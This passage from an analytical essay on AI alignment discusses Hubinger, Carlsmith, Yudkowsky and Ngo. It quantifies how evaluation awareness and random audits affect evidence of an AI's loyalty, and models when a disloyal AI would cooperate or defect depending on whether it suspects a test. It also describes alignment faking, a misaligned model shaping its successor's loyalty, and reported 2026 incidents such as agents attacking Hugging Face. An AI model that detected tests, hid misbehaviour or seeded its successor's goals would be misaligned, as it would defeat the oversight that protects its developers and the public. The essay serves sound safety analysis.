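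He also doubts that the step from safe situations to dangerous ones has to be large. Developers could raise a system's abilities only while it had no chance to do serious harm, then train and test it again at its new level before giving it important work. They might also check a random sample of its real work. If the AI can't tell which jobs people will check, its behaviour in those jobs is a fair guide to its behaviour in the rest. A laboratory that checked 300 random jobs would find nothing wrong only about 5 per cent of the time if the system misbehaved in 1 per cent of its jobs.

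Random checks protect less well against a single decisive act than against a plan with many steps. If people check one job in a hundred, an AI that needs to misbehave only once has a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice, but one that must misbehave in 200 separate jobs has only about a 13 per cent chance. The checks therefore work best against a system of limited capability, which would have to take many steps to gain much power.

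Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both are evidence, but they need not be equally strong. In the calculation above, one clean test lowered the probability of disloyalty from 50 to 44 per cent, while a single slip would have proved disloyalty. A real slip is weaker evidence than that, because a loyal model can break a rule through confusion, as Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did when it guessed at its next task.

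Carlsmith acknowledges some difficulties with his argument. An AI will override an inhibition that is too weak if it stands to gain enough. But an inhibition can also be too strong: an AI trained never to lie might become so anxious to avoid any risk of a false statement that it would be useless. Strange motives also make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. And the comparison with image classifiers assumes that the AI isn't deliberately misleading its testers. Unlike a classifier, an AI could perform well in tests in order to win people's trust. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, and wants earlier systems to help find a way to avoid relying on them.

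### Well-behaved models and the problems they have not met

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned". He said that if he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and those of a median human, he would probably choose Claude's. He was still very worried, because he thought these models had not yet faced the conditions that people had always expected to make alignment hard.

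One such condition is work that people can't check. Reviewers could still read what the models of 2025 had done and judge whether it was acceptable, though they sometimes needed help with long records. When they found a fault, they could correct it and check again. This method stops working once a system does things too complex for reviewers to understand.

Another is misbehaviour that the model hides well. Hubinger noted that misbehaving models had mostly given themselves away by writing out their reasoning and doing extravagant things such as blackmail. His explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters, but a weak model imitates a misaligned superintelligence badly, and training will not favour a character that performs badly. As models improve, they can play more capable characters successfully, and training may begin to select them. A misaligned character that capable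 would be much better at concealment. One critic answered that the training text contains no superintelligent behaviour to imitate, so bad characters will stay at about human level and people will continue to catch them. Hubinger replied that he expected a gradual shift, and that the crudeness of current misbehaviour suggested the shift had not gone far.

Hubinger worries most about open-ended reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world, which Ngo also considered the most dangerous kind of training. He thinks that enough of it will produce agents with lasting goals, and that most such agents would pretend to be aligned in order to keep those goals. Training by results would no longer correct them, because their results would look good. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this source at 20 to 25 per cent, from misaligned characters at 10 to 15 per cent, and from learning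 from text alone at 5 to 10 per cent. By late 2025 he had lowered the last figure to between 1 and 5 per cent, because larger models trained only to predict text had continued to behave as predictors.

That revision shows how evidence from limited systems can change a forecast. The evidence was relevant because the forecast concerned models that predict text at large scale, and existing models already did this. Hubinger said that developers had done little of the long-horizon training that concerned him, so the good behaviour of existing models could not lower his estimate of that risk in the same way. A laboratory therefore has to compare how models were trained as well as how capable they are. A model with mostly the same abilities as its predecessor may still have a different disposition if its developers rewarded it for making a profit over a year instead of for giving a correct answer.

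A critic argued, more hopefully, that if the present model is aligned, it can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly more capable, and that one can supervise the model after it. Alignment would then never have to survive a large jump in capability. But small risks add up over many steps. If each new model has a 95 per cent chance of being aligned when its predecessor is, the chance that alignment survives ten steps is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is about 90 per cent.

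Hubinger's main fear about this process is that a misaligned model used to design its successor could try to make the successor loyal to the current model. It wouldn't need to be able to take over the world itself, because it could leave that to the more capable successor. A model of limited capability would then have an important opportunity while a takeover was still far beyond it. A laboratory might let such a model choose its successor's training data even if it would never let it control a power station.

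### When a model recognises a test

All of this evidence is weaker if models can detect when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that there were already signs of models getting better at it. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names, conveniently placed secrets and decisions that must be made within minutes.

A clean record loses only some of its value as evidence of loyalty if a system can recognise a modest share of its tests, but nearly all of it if the system can recognise a large share. Suppose again that a disloyal system slips in 20 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real work, and never in the ones it recognises. The results below assume even odds, before testing, that the system is disloyal.

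| Share of tests the system recognises | Probability of disloyalty after ten clean tests | Clean tests needed to bring it down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 |
| Half | 26% | 21 |
| Four fifths | 40% | 54 |
| All | 50% | No number is enough |

If later models are better at recognising when they are being tested, they may appear to behave better without any improvement in their dispositions. A laboratory that compared only rates of misbehaviour would mistake this improved ability to recognise tests for better alignment.

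Knowing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would, as may have happened in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Behaviour in a recognised test is therefore poor evidence either way, and testers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measured.

A disloyal AI may cooperate because it is unsure whether it is being tested. The AI in the earlier example values control at 1, failure at 0 and cooperation at 0.6. It now sees an opportunity to take control, with a 90 per cent chance of success if the situation is real. If it believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the situation is a test, and that falling for a test counts as failure, its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. This is below the 0.6 it gets from cooperating, so it cooperates. If it becomes better at recognising tests and puts the chance of a test at only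 20 per cent, its chance of success rises to 0.72 and it defects, even though its goals and its power over the world have not changed.

One response, which Hubinger recommends, is to make tests more like real work by evaluating models on records of how researchers inside AI laboratories use them. He expects that models will eventually detect even these tests, because the records come from the past, which differs systematically from the present. But he thinks that the closer a test is to real use, the harder it is for a model to sabotage real work without first getting caught.

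Hubinger argues that a more capable model can pretend better during a test, but that it is less clear whether it can avoid thinking about the fact that it is pretending. If it can't, methods that read a model's internal activity might keep working after behavioural tests stop being informative. Yudkowsky warned that if developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. A laboratory can reduce this problem by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to check the result. It then has to be willing to stop when one of them finds something, because if it trains the model until that detector finds nothing, the detector is no longer an independent check.

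## Whether limited systems can do the needed work, and how long they stay limited

A laboratory could trust its own system completely and still be in danger, because another developer might build a stronger one with less care. A plan that relies on AI of limited capability therefore succeeds only if that AI can do useful work and has enough time to finish it before more capable systems are built.

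### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky expected that, even in the best case, human-level AI would be limited to a few groups for three months to two years. After that, so many groups would have it that one of them would make it intelligent enough to destroy the world. He concluded that somebody had to use an early system to perform a pivotal act, which would stop anyone else from building an uncontrollable AI.

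His usual example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip that developers use to train AI. He did not want anyone to do this, and he thought other acts would be easier to align because machines released into the open face many complications. He used the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires and how politically unacceptable such an act would be.

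In 2022 he stated the general claim: "There are no pivotal weak acts." He told Ngo that he could build something very safe if saving the world took no ability. If human-level ability were enough to end the danger, people could already end it without AI, but nobody seems to know how. The act must therefore take ability well above human level, so weakness can't be what keeps the system safe.

Ngo suggested two acts that seem to need less power. AI might help monitor every advanced project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might persuade leaders to slow progress by producing arguments and demonstrations of the danger. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not accept enough monitoring, and that if they would, they could start monitoring without AI. He thought superhuman persuasion was close to the worst field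 in which to try to align a machine.

He overlooks cost in his reply on monitoring. If inspecting every large training run took 100,000 skilled people, no government would hire them, but one might pay for 100,000 copies of a competent model. Demonstrations also need not involve manipulation. Ngo expected the case for taking alignment seriously to grow stronger as people found compelling examples of misbehaviour, and an agent breaking into a company's computers would be one.

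Others doubt that safety depends on one decisive act. Ngo said that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there is no single brilliant insight for an AI scientist to find, and that safety will come from several imperfect layers of protection. Limited systems could help with many of those layers. But a careful laboratory's protections do not restrain a careless one, so Yudkowsky's worry about other developers remains.

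### Alignment research as the useful work

Ngo's main candidate was for AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. This has since become a common plan. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* describes it as central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to several plans by individual researchers.

Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a particularly dangerous job to give an AI because he believed it required writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. An AI that understands AI code deeply can build a successor, and one that understands people deeply can manipulate them. He hoped that people could confine a superintelligence to designing tiny machines, which would be lethally dangerous but less so than work on AI code or human psychology. He expected the first workable method to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking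 about dangerous subjects it did not need.

A reader of the exchange suggested hiding details of the physical world and human biology from a research AI, so that it could not plan a takeover. Developers have instead trained their models on an enormous range of human writing, and Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Yudkowsky's objection now has to be about depth of knowledge, since a model can know as much psychology as a well-read person without being able to talk anyone into anything.

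Another commenter based a counter-argument on Yudkowsky's own position. Yudkowsky thinks people can do useful alignment research but cannot perform a pivotal act. The commenter inferred that the research requires less ability, so there should be a range of ability in which a system could do the research faster than people but could not perform a pivotal act. The commenter did not know how wide this range was, and allowed that AI might cross it very quickly. The commenter also thought a system within the range might not be safe, because causing a catastrophe might take less ability than preventing one.

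The argument is evidence that systems too weak for a pivotal act can do some alignment research, but not that they can do enough. People have worked on the problem for years without solving it. If the remaining work took 1,000 researcher-years and could be divided perfectly, 500 people would need two years, and 10,000 copies of a model would need about five weeks. But if the work required an idea that nobody at human level could have, extra copies would not help.

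A more modest use of limited systems is to make human researchers better. One commenter pointed out that researchers avoid approaches that depend on a statement they expect to be hard to prove. With a very strong theorem prover, they could test such statements with little effort and explore more freely. This needs only the kind of AI that Yudkowsky considered relatively safe, although much of alignment is hard to state as a theorem.

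Judging the research is also hard. Yudkowsky has imagined a funder that holds an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about AI risk. The judges always reward the essay that says the risk is even smaller than the funder thought. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges, even if it had no wish for power, and its answers could still lead a laboratory into danger.

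*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole plan of having AI solve alignment. It argues that companies with this plan are admitting they cannot solve alignment themselves, and are relying on an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. The method's novelty is a good reason not to stake everything on it, but a weaker reason not to try it on small problems, where people can find out whether it works.

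*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* asks whether companies will use these systems for alignment or mostly to make AI more capable. A company that assigned 5 per cent of its automated researchers to alignment and the rest to capabilities might speed up both but leave itself less time to use the alignment results.

### What AI has contributed so far

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures, and it compared their work with human work on seven of them. In this kind of task, an agent has to find a change that makes a known failure less common. Testers can measure how often a model shows the failure before and after the change, and check that the model has not become worse at other things. The agent can also try many ideas and keep whichever scores best.

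This useful work is the sort of result Ngo hoped for. But somebody had to identify each failure first, and mitigating a failure does not necessarily remove its cause. A change can also suppress a fault in the test while leaving it in place elsewhere. Hubinger worries most about problems that people cannot yet measure, such as a lasting goal that a model conceals.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July 2026 test of a harder kind of task. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant, and no program could score those decisions. The researchers who had written the papers rejected both of the agents' results.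 Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may judge an answer too harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's result is what one would expect if agents are much better at improving a score than at deciding what is worth measuring. The rejections are also mildly reassuring, because they show that experts could still recognise inadequate work. But recognising it took people who already knew the subject well, and a laboratory with thousands of automated researchers would soon have too few of them to check its work.

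### How fast the range is passing

METR, which tests what AI agents can do, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figures below are for a success rate of 50 per cent.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
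| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published the figures for the first three models in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit, and the chart no longer shows clearly whether progress is speeding up.

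The estimated rate of growth depends on the period. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth would produce a horizon of about 58 hours at the slowest rate, 128 hours at the four-month rate and 275 hours at the fastest. That range is about one and a half to nearly seven working weeks.

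An agent with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. A model fails half the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, so it would complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. This makes it less useful for long research projects, and would also make a plan to take control less likely to succeed. But failures matter much less if the agent can retry without anyone noticing.

While growth is exponential, a much wider gap between useful and dangerous ability adds only a modest amount of time. Suppose, very crudely, that dangerous projects are eight times as long as the projects an agent must manage to be useful. If the length of project that agents can manage doubles every four months, the stage in which they are useful but not yet dangerous would last a year. If dangerous projects were a thousand times as long, it would last a little over three years.

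*The Problem* suggests that AI will not linger near human level. It notes that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, and that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But the three days covered only the training of a finished design. In a later session, Yudkowsky noted that the Alpha series had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best. He said this had made him think the gap between ordinary and exceptional human ability was a little wider than he had believed.

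*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* gives a different reason to doubt that there will be a distinct safe stage. Current systems have very uneven abilities, so there may be no clear gap between AI that can do expert research independently and powerful agents in wide use. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber abilities, and released it in September 2026 with restrictions on what the public version would do. By then, a model could be dangerous in one field while its research judgement was still unreliable in another.

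### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI makes AI research faster, the period when AI is useful but still limited could end sooner than past trends suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind these figures.

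OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

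Broader measures show less acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index. Its September 2026 figures show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a fairly steady rate that is faster than before 2024. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

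Both sets of figures could be right, because a project can speed up much less than one of its parts. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a ten-month project and AI makes it five times faster, the project still takes 6.8 months. Researchers must also choose questions, wait for experiments and find enough computing power. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found this pattern in software generally. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent.

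However, steady progress doesn't prove that AI is contributing little. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help. The evidence supports the claim that AI is making a real contribution to development, but it does not yet show the self-reinforcing growth that would make past trends a poor guide.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can keep their systems limited for longer by slowing down, and two leading developers briefly did so in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

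In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

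These pauses gave people time to repair particular faults but did little to lengthen the stage as a whole, since a two-week pause delays one company by about two weeks and doesn't delay its competitors. The wider pause, which stops a company's best models from using tools, also stops them from doing most kinds of alignment research, so mainly human researchers and weaker models can use the extra time.

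Longer pauses would need cooperation. In his essay, Amodei called for companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

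This difficulty had already come up in the 2021 discussions. Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear technology that produces gold, and more gold the higher somebody turns the dial, until at some unmarked point the atmosphere catches fire. Nuclear weapons produced no such profits, which made it easier for the great powers to restrict them. He expected an effective ban on advanced AI to require threats of military force, even against former allies.

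Carl Shulman persuaded him that control might be somewhat easier because the most advanced chips depended on a single supply chain. In comments on Ngo's summary, they agreed that if the key manufacturer disappeared, the rest of the world would probably need more than two years but less than ten to replace it. Restrictions on chips could therefore provide a delay of years rather than weeks, but better methods would gradually weaken them. Ngo cited an estimate that software had become 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, a job that needed 44,000 chips would need only 1,000 seven years later.

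### The 2021 predictions after five years

Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected AI to succeed at mathematics before science. Ngo predicted that mathematics, like Go, could be done with shallow pattern-finding, and Yudkowsky had the same impression. Yudkowsky was comfortable with the idea that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while the world was still safe, but much less comfortable with an AI that could design molecular machinery.

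They were right about mathematics. In July 2025 the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5 per cent. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

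Ngo also expected AI to become superhuman at programming and much other office work before it became fully general. Programming has come a long way toward that, although people still direct and correct the agents. His expectation about long-term action is harder to check, because the experimenter he imagined did excellent work for hours or days and lost track of it only over a week or a month, while METR's measurements become unreliable beyond about two working days. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues completed the engineering but fell short of that experimenter in one respect, because experts did not accept their science. So far, AI has become capable at mathematics and programming first, then at work lasting a day or more, and original science still lags. This counts somewhat against Ngo's thesis that understanding would develop well ahead of agency, at least where agency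 means persistence.

Yudkowsky was fairly sure that neither GPT-4 nor a GPT-5 that was just a larger GPT-3 would produce sound scientific papers. He was right about GPT-4, but GPT-5 was not a clean test of the second prediction because developers had added much more than size by then. He said he would be surprised if people found a way to get such papers from shallow systems within five years, but he could not rule it out.

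It is still unclear whether limited systems can do the needed work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even a clear success might not settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky said he would suspect that a model able to do science had learned something deep after all. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky's low opinion of published papers made it hard to find a test whose result they would predict differently.

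They also disagreed about how capable narrow AI could become. Yudkowsky suspected that such systems would remain worse at scientific reasoning than even a person of low intelligence. Ngo thought they would pass that level, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they then stopped in the small gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. Language models have clearly passed Yudkowsky's limit, unless he would no longer call them narrow. But they have also spent several years in the gap that Ngo considered small, answering science questions better than most people while falling short of the best researchers.

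The evidence from language models is mixed. Yudkowsky doubted that larger versions of GPT-3 would reach general intelligence. He expected a dangerous system to have a setting that could be turned up to make it more capable, as a chess program plays better when it searches further. GPT-3 had no such setting. Language models got much further than he expected, partly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. The length of reasoning is roughly the kind of setting he described. Ngo had expected deep learning to produce agents that reasoned about the world in increasingly impressive ways, but took no firm position on how many new methods this would require.

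Ngo expected people to take the danger more seriously as examples of misalignment accumulated, and that forecast has held up fairly well. The companies' pauses in 2026 were a direct response to incidents with their own agents. But the response has been mostly voluntary, and Ngo had already concluded that the strongest measures would take more competent effort than he expected from governments.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the time available is the hardest to score. He expected the world to spend less than five years with AI of roughly human ability before somebody could make it capable enough to destroy the world. He described this as less firmly determined than some of his other beliefs, and he did not say what event would mark the start of the five years. If they started with GPT-4 in March 2023, they end in March 2028. If they started in late 2025, when agents began to work for a day at a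 time, they end in late 2030. If AI is still only roughly human in ability in 2031, and no more dangerous system is in sight, that would count against his estimate with either starting point.
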